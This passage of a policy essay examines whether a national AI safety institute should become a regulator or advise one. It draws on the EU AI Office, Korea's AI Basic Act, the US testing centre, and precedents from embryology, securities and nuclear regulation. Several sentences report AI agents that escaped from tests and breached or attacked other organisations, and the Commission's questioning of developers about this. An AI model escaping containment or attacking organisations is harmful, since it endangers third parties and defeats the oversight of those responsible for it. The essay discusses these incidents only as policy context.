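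| Meta's Llama models that process images | European Union | Indefinitely, from 2024 | Data protection and AI rules |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | European Union and UK | Nearly three months in 2024–25 | OpenAI named none |

These cases give Reynolds some support. Companies do withhold products from places whose rules they dislike, and Meta wrote the exclusion into its licences, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But most of the delays lasted only weeks or months, and the disputes were mainly about personal data and competition rather than safety tests. Britain missed the launch of Sora along with the EU, despite having no AI statute.

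The closest test of his argument is the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, and Meta refused to sign but did not leave the EU market. The Act lets the AI Office demand access to the most powerful models, but it does not require every developer to submit a model to a government tester before release. A British law that did would go further and might meet more resistance.

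Britain also has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million. A company that would accept a burden to keep its EU customers might not accept it to keep its British ones. Smaller companies have already left over British rules. Imgur, an American image-sharing site, blocked British users in September 2025 after the data protection regulator warned that it intended to fine Imgur's owner. The largest platforms stayed in Britain despite the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

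Parliament could reduce the remaining risk by tying an access duty to selling a model in Britain, keeping the first penalties small, and letting the regulator accept an American agency's full test report whenever Washington blocked direct access. The regulator would then have to trust the agency's test, but an American company could comply without defying its own government.

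## Become the regulator or advise a separate one?

Parliament could give either the institute or another body the power to demand models. Premise 3 of the option-value argument allows both. But keeping the staff together in the handover may damage their relationships with developers, while protecting those relationships may leave the regulator short of staff.

### Three ways to hand over an institute

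Inheritance can take three forms. In a conversion, the institute becomes the regulator. In a partial transfer, parliament creates a new regulator and some of the institute's staff, tests and records move to it. In the third form, the institute becomes a permanent adviser and another body holds the powers.

Turning the institute into the regulator keeps the team together. The engineer who ran a test works alongside the lawyer who drafts the order, and nobody has to negotiate over who may see the logs. The main drawback is less candour, including from the institute itself. AISI published the weaknesses of its Zero Energy test along with the result. A regulator planning an order against OpenAI might have hesitated to do that. A court would probably have made it disclose the weaknesses anyway, but officials who expect to be sued have less reason to publish exploratory work that they cannot yet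 defend. Casework would also take priority over research.

With a partial transfer, the new regulator can set its own pay, hire its own lawyers and take only the staff who want to do enforcement work, while the institute continues its research. But both bodies need the same scarce engineers. If 40 of the institute's 100 or so technical staff moved, the regulator would start with a small team and the institute would have to rebuild. Developers would also have to agree to the transfer of anything they had shared in confidence, unless the statute overrode their confidentiality agreements.

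A permanent adviser keeps most of its freedom to publish and some of its standing with developers. The joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute preferred this form for that reason, which is also one argument for the separate regulator that MPs have proposed. It is hard to decide what the adviser should tell the regulator. Developers will treat talking to the adviser as talking to the regulator if it has to pass on everything, but the regulator will have to repeat the tests if it passes on nothing. A workable rule might send formal test results to the regulator and keep informal exchanges confidential unless they revealed a serious danger, much as NASA keeps pilots' reports from the FAA except after accidents or crimes.

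### The embryologists' voluntary authority

The closest British precedent is in fertility medicine. In July 1984 an inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Ministers did not legislate. In February 1985 a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to ban embryo research passed its second reading by 238 votes to 66, though opponents later delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. That March, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority.

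The authority visited clinics and laboratories and approved those that followed its guidelines, which banned research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation and limited how many embryos a doctor could transfer to a patient. Researchers had reason to comply, since the Medical Research Council also funded much of their work. Private clinics had less reason to. Ian Craft, a London specialist, openly disputed the limit on transfers, and the authority had no legal way to stop him. In 1989 it changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority as a reminder to ministers that they had not yet passed the law.

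Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, after MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing on 1 August 1991, six years and five months after the voluntary authority was founded but only nine months after the Act.

The voluntary authority's rules carried over to the HFEA better than anything else did. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Act, and the HFEA's first code of practice built on the voluntary guidelines. The old approvals had no legal force, so clinics had to apply again. The HFEA's register of treatments starts on the day it began licensing, so people conceived from donated sperm before then cannot use it to trace the donor. The HFEA had few staff to inherit because the voluntary authority had relied on unpaid members and a small secretariat.

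This supports premise 3, but the voluntary authority was closer to a regulator than AISI is. It approved named clinics against written rules, whereas AISI has said it will not designate any AI system as safe. An official inquiry had also recommended the statutory body before the voluntary one existed. The doctors and scientists were filling a gap until a law was passed, and they had a strong motive to make the law work because the most likely alternative was a ban.

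### A committee that became an authority

The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) is a clearer case of conversion. The European Commission created it in June 2001 to advise on financial markets and coordinate its members, the national regulators. Its guidelines were not binding. In February 2009, after the financial crisis, a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended replacing CESR and its sister committees for banking and insurance with authorities that had binding powers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) replaced CESR on 1 January 2011, nine and a half years after CESR was created and less than two years after the group's report.

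The regulation that created ESMA made it CESR's legal successor, with all its assets, liabilities and pending work. Existing employment contracts ran until they expired and could not be extended, but staff could compete for EU posts in a selection open only to them. ESMA kept CESR's guidelines in use until it replaced them. CESR had never supervised companies itself, so ESMA inherited no licences. ESMA first supervised companies in July 2011, when it became responsible for credit rating agencies. It imposed its first fine, of €30,000, in 2015.

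CESR had an advantage that an AI safety institute lacks, since its members already ran national regulators with powers and knew how to investigate and penalise. ESMA also got its powers only after the harm was done. The handover went smoothly once politicians had decided on it, but the committee's years of advice had not led them to do so before the crisis.

### Separating promotion from safety

The United States deliberately separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety, but critics came to doubt that it could do both. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting. Engineers from the AEC and its laboratories voiced doubts about the systems, which their managers had played down. The 1973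 oil crisis then led the federal government to want a new agency to develop energy sources, and in October 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory staff and opened in January 1975, with existing rules and licences still in force.

The split separated regulation from promotion and left research on both sides. Congress gave the NRC its own office of safety research so that it wouldn't depend on the promoters for its science. The case is therefore a poor argument for keeping testers away from enforcement, but a better one for moving an AI regulator out of DSIT, which is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow.

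| | Embryology | Securities | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | New body that inherited the rules | Conversion | Split of an existing regulator |
| Staff | Few to pass on | Could compete for posts reserved for them | Regulatory staff moved together |
| Codes and rules | Shaped the Act and the first code | Stayed in use until ESMA replaced them | Stayed in force |
| Records | Statutory register started afresh | All passed to ESMA | Regulatory files went to the NRC |
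| Licences | Clinics had to apply again | None to pass on | Stayed valid |
| Founding of the old body, or its double role, to the new body at work | 6 years 5 months | 9 years 7 months | About 20 years |
| Law to the new body at work | 9 months | 5 weeks; 7 months to its first supervision of companies | 3 months |
| Trigger | An inquiry, then the threat of a ban | The financial crisis | Distrust of the AEC and the oil crisis |

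The gap between passing the law and having a working regulator was much shorter in these cases than the 17 months that Ofcom and the CMA needed. Ofcom and the CMA also had experienced teams, so staff alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the HFEA and ESMA inherited rules that people had used for years, whereas Ofcom had to write and consult on its codes after the Online Safety Act passed. If so, an institute could save a future regulator more time by drafting standards that companies get used to following than by hiring another 50 engineers. But the comparison is rough, because Parliament now expects more consultation than it did in 1990, and fertility clinics were far less able to fight a new regulator than the largest technology companies are.

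### Advisers that regulators have to answer

A regulator may ignore a permanent adviser that has no powers. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advised the AEC, warned that there was not enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and did not publish the warning. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly on every application to build a power reactor. In 1966 part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted after loose metal blocked the coolant, but the accident did not harm the public. The committee moved to the NRC in 1975 and still advises it.

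The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is in a similar position. It cannot order an airline to change anything, but the transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days, which makes the board harder to ignore. Nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have one less reason to hold back.

A law could give an AI safety institute both protections without giving it any power over developers. The law could also require the regulator to publish its reasons when it decides not to act on a dangerous test result. Without such a rule, the institute would have to rely on publicity and persuasion, as AISI does now, but it would need to persuade a regulator as well as ministers.

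### How often do advisory bodies become regulators?

The HFEA and ESMA don't show that advisory bodies usually gain powers, because people remember them for having succeeded. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is easy to leave out because ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing and never did. Two successes would be a rate of 20 percent if ten bodies had once been expected to become regulators, but 2 percent if a hundred had, and the two cases would look the same either way. ESMA's sister authorities for banking and insurance don't add two more independent successes, since one political decision created all three.

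No published study appears to count how many bodies without powers later became regulators. The nearest research counts how long government bodies survive. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 American federal organisations he identified in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that, by 1997, politicians had ended 62 percent of the federal agencies created after 1946. The results differ partly because Kaufman compared two dates and so missed every body founded and closed in between. An argument from a few well-known conversions similarly leaves out the bodies that never converted.

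A proper count would start with every advisory body whose founders or ministers expected it to gain powers, and follow each until it converted, passed its work to a regulator or closed. Bodies still waiting would have to be counted separately, because some may yet convert. Until someone does this, the precedents can show how a handover happens and what tends to get lost, but not how likely it is.

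### South Korea: a legal footing without powers

South Korea has given its institute the statutory basis that the British government promised. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The Act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an AI safety institute to research and analyse risks. This is Article 12 in the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) promulgated in January. The institute had hardly begun work when the Act passed, so the law cannot have been based on its findings.

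The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, to assess and reduce risks. Officials called these duties for frontier AI a world first. The minister can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about £15,000. The institute itself will oversee assessments of safety and trust, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

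This is the third form of inheritance, an adviser beside an enforcer, although here the enforcer is a minister. A legal footing has made the Korean institute more permanent, but it still works largely by agreement and needs developers' goodwill. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, reported that the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026 to cooperate on the safety of advanced models and on high-risk fields. Its staff test Korean and foreign models for cyber risks, threats to national security and unsafe behaviour by autonomous agents, as 정 (2026) described in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*.

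It isn't yet clear whether the ministry's powers make developers more cooperative, because the grace period runs until January 2027. The maximum fine is so small that developers may care more about their reputation and their dealings with the Korean government than about the penalty. The Act is likely to remain the main source of developers' duties for some time. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) reports that the government said in November 2026 it would rely on the Act and existing laws first, and legislate separately only for gaps such as defence.

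### The EU AI Office: built to enforce

The EU's AI Office followed a different order. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it after negotiators had agreed on what the AI Act would contain, but before the Act was law. The decision gave the Office the job of enforcing the coming law, developing tests for general-purpose models and investigating breaches. The Office drew its officials from the European Commission department it belongs to. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024, 29 months before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

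In between, the Office did much of what an advisory institute does. It worked with developers on the code of practice, published guidelines and recruited specialists. But developers knew when its powers would start, and those powers needed no further vote. In the terms of the worked example, the EU built its capacity after most of the uncertainty about q had been resolved. Some uncertainty remained, because lawmakers can postpone a date they have set. They postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, some of which now apply only from December 2027, but did not change the start date for general-purpose models.

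*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to be used in sequence. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, possibly with access to its source code, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Before the later steps, it can open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, with a formal place for negotiation before the severe sanctions.

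The Office's first months give some early evidence on whether cooperation continues once enforcement begins. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's approach until August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office still wanted a "constructive dialogue".

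In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies replied. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but the Commission said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

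So the Office has used its powers to get answers, which an institute could not guarantee. Four months is too short to judge whether engineers at the two companies now tell the Office less than they used to. The investigations may also expose a gap in the law. Stanciuc notes that the Act exempts research, and that legal experts doubted whether it covers incidents during testing. A voluntary institute, by contrast, can discuss research with anyone willing to talk about it.

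The Office is also short of testers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 of the Office's 140-plus staff (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Either figure is less than half the number of technical staff at the UK institute. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and called for more capacity to check them.

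Outside scientists make up part of the shortfall. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities. If the panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model without first showing that the company's documents were inadequate. The panel is an adviser, but its alerts have legal effect, which gives it a stronger position than the Korean or British institute. Its members work part-time, however, and cannot replace a permanent testing team.

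None of the three AI bodies is independent of political leaders:

| | Legal basis | Who can compel frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No statute | No frontier AI regulator exists |
| Korean institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | The science minister |
| EU AI Office | A Commission decision, then the AI Act | The Commission, acting through the Office |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office alone can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. But it is part of a Commission department, and the Commission takes the formal decisions on fines. It also has a version of the AEC's old conflict, because its founding decision gave it the job of supporting faster development and use of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, and only two (AI safety, and regulation and compliance) deal mainly with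 risk and rules. The conflict may be milder than the AEC's, because the most powerful models the Office supervises are American while much of its promotional work is meant to help European companies. The conflict would sharpen if a European developer such as Mistral, which has signed the code of practice, came under investigation.

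## What makes a state use the option or let it lapse

Developers knew two years in advance when the EU AI Office would gain its powers. Those that work with the UK institute have no such date, only a general assurance that ministers will legislate if they need to. The option-value argument depends on that assurance being true (premise 5) and on the state having no better way to keep the option open (premise 6). Both premises depend on what politicians do, so better staff and better tests cannot make either one true.

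### An option without a contract

A call option is a contract that fixes the price and expiry date and obliges the seller to hand over the share on request. A state that postpones regulation has no such contract. Parliament can pass a law at any time, but it has no guarantee that it will then have a team of engineers or a developer's cooperation.

The political difficulty of passing a law also changes. Ministers have to find parliamentary time, risk quarrels with companies and allied governments, and take the blame if a popular product disappears. A scandal can make a law easier to pass within days, and a threat of tariffs can make it harder just as fast. In June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would scrap its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax was already law, so a state can back down even after it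 has exercised an option.

Nobody knows when the option to regulate expires. Suppose, for illustration, that the state has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its practical ability to regulate. It then has about a 59 percent chance of keeping that ability for five years, or about 33 percent if the yearly risk is 20 percent. By then, the government that paid for the institute may also have left office, and its successors may not want the option.

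### Dependence and foreign pressure

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes one way the option can lapse, known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his cases, lead in petrol, carmakers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners had built plants to make it, so removing the lead meant changing both. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol only in 2000, more than 70 years after oil companies first sold it.

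An AI safety institute helps with the first half of the dilemma, because it can find some dangers before they reach the public. It does nothing about the second half. While its staff run tests, hospitals, banks and government departments build their work around the same models, and each one that does so adds a reason not to restrict them. Reynolds's worry about losing access to frontier models is already an argument from dependence, and it will get stronger every year. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem and recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct.

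Dependence on AI models makes some rules far more disruptive but has little effect on others. An order to withdraw a model that thousands of companies use would disrupt them severely, but a duty to submit the next model for testing would hardly affect them. A state that waits may therefore keep the option to demand information long after banning a model has stopped being realistic.

Trade commitments can also narrow the choice. The CPTPP, a trade agreement that binds Australia and the UK, generally stops members from demanding access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale if the owner comes from another member country. The United States is not a member, so the clause does not protect OpenAI or Anthropic, but a future trade deal between the UK or Australia and the United States could contain a broader one. In June 2025 the American government gave its AI testing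 body the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). That body is the UK institute's closest partner, so the partner has instructions to oppose at least some of the laws Britain might want to pass.

### The redirection of the American institute

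That instruction was part of a larger change. The Biden administration had founded the US AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress, so the next administration could change its purpose without one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained about "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from reducing long-term risk to promoting innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

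The centre's work changed less than its name. Lutnick still wanted it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre later published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and expanded its agreements with American developers.

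In 2026, however, the centre lost much of its standing. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, lasted four days as its director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the parent agency took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a reversal. But it gave classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA. That month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican,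 wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its funding for 2026 is about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

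The option did not fully lapse. The centre kept testing models and still employed respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. A later Congress could build on this work and expertise. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors of AI models. Politics can also reopen an option, as when the administration that dismissed safety rules in 2025 was asking for early access to models a year later. But the centre lost its public voice and its influence on decisions, and a future regulator would have to rebuild both.

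### Does an institute make a law less likely?

The institutes' critics raise a different objection, the substitution objection, which is that an institute can itself be a reason why the state never legislates. When MPs demand a law, a minister can point to the institute and reply that the government is already managing the risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in May 2024 that several countries had founded institutes instead of making binding rules. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports a similar warning from critics of Trump's June 2026 order, who said that voluntary testing offered only "performative reassurances" and would change little about how companies release models.

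*From Turing to Tomorrow*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Britain responded to ChatGPT with an institute and a summit but refrained from regulating frontier development. This order of events does not prove the objection, because a government already reluctant to regulate would have done the same, and without an institute it might have done nothing.

The closest experiments concern promises by companies. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voluntary environmental programmes affected the views of American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which the possibility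 that companies will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two studies with over 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from pesticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. A repeat of the earlier test of an industry-wide programme found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information. People thought the problem was already being fixed, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight a law, and these two reactions probably cancelled out. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*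 (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that corporate action could increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

An institute is part of the government, so these results may not apply to it. Voters might find government scientists more reassuring than Coca-Cola, or might take a working institute as proof that regulation is feasible. But public opinion may not be the obstacle. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies. If an institute makes a law much less likely, it probably does so by reassuring ministers and officials. Kim and colleagues studied only the public, so the most relevant evidence is Malhotra and colleagues' result for officials, which concerns environmental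 rules.

### The reply that findings create pressure

Defenders of institutes answer that published findings make inaction harder. After Zero Energy, if a minister described autonomous hacking as speculative, any MP could cite a government test that had shown it.

An experiment, again from environmental policy, gives some support for this. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava randomly gave people a neutral text, a text about companies' voluntary measures, or that second text followed by an accusation that the measures were a sham. The accusation made people think the measures worked less well. An institute that exposes weak safeguards could similarly undo the reassurance that its existence provides.

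The American order to stop publishing also fits this reply, since officials have less reason to suppress reports that nobody acts on. They may instead have wanted to keep hacking methods secret. Either way, the reply holds only for an institute that is free to publish, and a government under pressure can take that freedom away if no statute protects it. Pressure can also fail, as it did when Reynolds ruled out compulsory testing five days after the Zero Energy paper appeared.

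An experiment on legislators and officials would be more informative than a comparison of countries with and without institutes, because governments that dislike regulation may be the ones that prefer institutes. Researchers could randomly divide the participants into three groups, tell the first nothing about the institute, tell the second that it exists and tests models, and tell the third the same but add one of its alarming findings. They would then ask everyone whether they support a specific bill. Support should be lower in the second group than in the first if the substitution objection is right, and higher in the third than in the first if the reply is right. Both could be right, in which case the effect of a real institute would depend on how often it published alarming findings and whether ministers heard about them.

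Records of decisions would also help. If ministers' private advice repeatedly gave the institute's work as a reason to postpone a bill, that would support the objection. If officials reopened a bill soon after a particular test result, and cited it, that would support the reply. These records usually stay secret for years, so it is hard to tell whether any delaying effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter lead time.

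### Why laws follow incidents

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation of when governments act. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it as three separate streams. In the problem stream, politicians' attention jumps from one issue to another. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work out solutions that are practical and acceptable. In the politics stream, elections and changes in the public mood give politicians a reason to act or not. Major change is possible only when all three streams come together in a short "policy window", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

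An incident can move two of the streams at once by drawing attention to the problem and giving politicians a motive to act. But a workable law takes more than a few weeks to write, so somebody has to have one ready. In the United States, for example, Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, mainly to lower prices, but it stalled. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, had nearly reached their own market. That October Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill that required companies to prove that new drugs worked but left out most of his provisions on prices.

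Kefauver's success supports premise 2, since a prepared solution and an experienced regulator made quick reform possible. It also shows the flaw in relying on incidents, because the reform came after children had already been harmed. A drug disaster in one place can still help protect people elsewhere from the next one. Premise 5 holds only if AI works the same way, with smaller accidents coming first and frightening politicians enough to act. An event like the breach of Australia's Medicare system can serve as such a warning, but there is no guarantee that a milder accident will come before the worst one.

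Governments can also respond to a warning without passing a law. The White House finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, it had not released the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). After further alarms in September, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and in October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). According to the Commons Social Change Library's summary of Kingdon's book, a policy window can close when the problem has "been seemingly fixed". A voluntary framework may look like a fix whether or not it works,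 which is a version of the substitution objection.

Elections also create opportunities to use the option. Democrats take the majority in Congress in January 2027, and the industry coalition Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that perhaps nothing would happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and politicians suddenly want to strengthen the testing centre.

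Kingdon's account is better at explaining a law afterwards than at predicting one. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges criticism that researchers use his terms loosely and define them differently. Kingdon also developed the theory for the US federal government, where power is divided. A British government with a solid majority can create its own policy window, so lack of opportunity is a weaker excuse when it does not legislate.

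### Making use of the option more likely

A state that distrusts its future self can try to commit it in advance. Five devices do this to different degrees, and each leaves something for somebody to do when the danger appears:

| Device | What still has to happen |
|---|---|
| A draft bill kept ready | Parliament has to pass it |
| Dormant powers | Ministers have to activate them |
| A legal trigger tied to a finding | An official has to make the finding |
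| A fixed review date | Ministers have to act on the review |
| A duty to answer warnings | Ministers have to reply, but not to act |

A draft bill is the easiest to arrange because it needs no vote. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials drafted a bill for an influenza outbreak. They adapted it in March 2020, and the Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it. The speed had drawbacks, as MPs had one day to debate the bill, and prosecutors who reviewed the first 44 charges under the act found that all were wrong. A draft AI bill would also go out of date unless officials kept revising it. Lord Holmes's 2023 private member's bill is not a ready substitute, because it would make ministers create an AI Authority mainly to coordinate existing regulators. A draft alone would not shorten the long delay after the law passed, but officials could shorten it by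 consulting on the draft and its codes in advance.

Dormant powers also avoid the need for a later vote. The joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute suggested something similar, a narrow bill that ministers could bring into force in stages. The danger is that ministers never activate the powers. In 2010 Parliament passed rules on sustainable drainage for new buildings in England and Wales. Wales activated them in 2019, but by 2025 England still had not. Politicians can also be tempted to use existing powers without evidence. The US government used existing export-control powers against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers, in which CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little.

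A legal trigger takes some of the decision away from ministers. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for vehicles once its head judges that their emissions endanger health. In December 2007 EPA officials emailed such a finding on greenhouse gases to the White House, where staff declined to open it. The agency issued the finding two years later, under a new president, and standards for cars followed in 2010. In 2025, under another president, it began withdrawing the finding. A trigger therefore moves the political dispute from whether to pass a law to whether to make the finding. If a voluntary AI test could bring binding rules into force, developers would also have a strong reason to refuse it, so the law would have to include a power to demand access.

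In early 2024, British ministers said they were open to legislation once further conditions had been met. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that this might be "too little, too late". The conditions were not binding, and those ministers lost office that July.

A fixed date works well when ministers would lose something by missing it. In July 2014 Parliament rushed through a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The act required an independent review and expired at the end of 2016. Its replacement became law a month before the deadline, because the government badly wanted to keep the powers. Ministers who are reluctant to regulate AI have no powers to lose, so a review alone would produce a report and perhaps nothing else. Parliament could instead have a regulator's powers begin on a set date unless MPs voted to postpone them. The EU did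 something close to this. The drawback is that the date may come long before or after the danger.

The mildest device is a legal duty to respond. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must respond each year to the progress report of the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body. After 15 years of these responses, the committee found in 2024 that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Campaigners twice persuaded the High Court that the government's climate plans were unlawful, but they relied on other duties in the act, which set binding limits on emissions. A duty to respond would still help the UK institute, whose open letter to the prime minister created no legal obligation to reply. It would put ministers' reasons for doing nothing on record, and MPs could compare those reasons with the next test result.

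Premise 6 is therefore false as a general claim, because a state can found an institute and also use several of these devices. Defenders of the premise can fairly say that all but the draft bill normally need legislation, which a reluctant government will not pass. But a duty to reply or a dormant power to demand information would burden developers very little today, and ministers could support either while still believing it is too early to restrict any model. If they refuse even these measures, their promise to act decisively later deserves less trust.

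## Australia: guardrails dropped in 2025, a regulator announced in 2026

In December 2025 Australian ministers dropped mandatory guardrails for AI and promised to act decisively if needed. Eleven months later they announced a regulator for frontier AI, though they have not yet introduced a bill. Australia is an early test of premise 5, that a state which waits will act in time. It also shows how much a new institute can contribute, since Australia's was less than a year old when ministers announced the regulator.

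### Ten duties for high-risk AI

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published the guardrails proposal, which set out ten duties for companies. They would have had to make someone accountable for compliance, manage risks, check the quality of their data, test their systems and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, let them challenge its decisions, share information along the supply chain, keep records and pass a formal assessment.

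These duties would have applied to two kinds of high-risk AI. One was AI whose foreseeable uses could seriously affect people's rights, health, safety or legal position, such as software that ranks job applicants. The other was advanced general-purpose models, including frontier models, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks, until 4 October, to comment. In the same release, Husic said Australians wanted stronger protections on AI. He also published a voluntary standard with nearly the same duties, which companies could adopt immediately.

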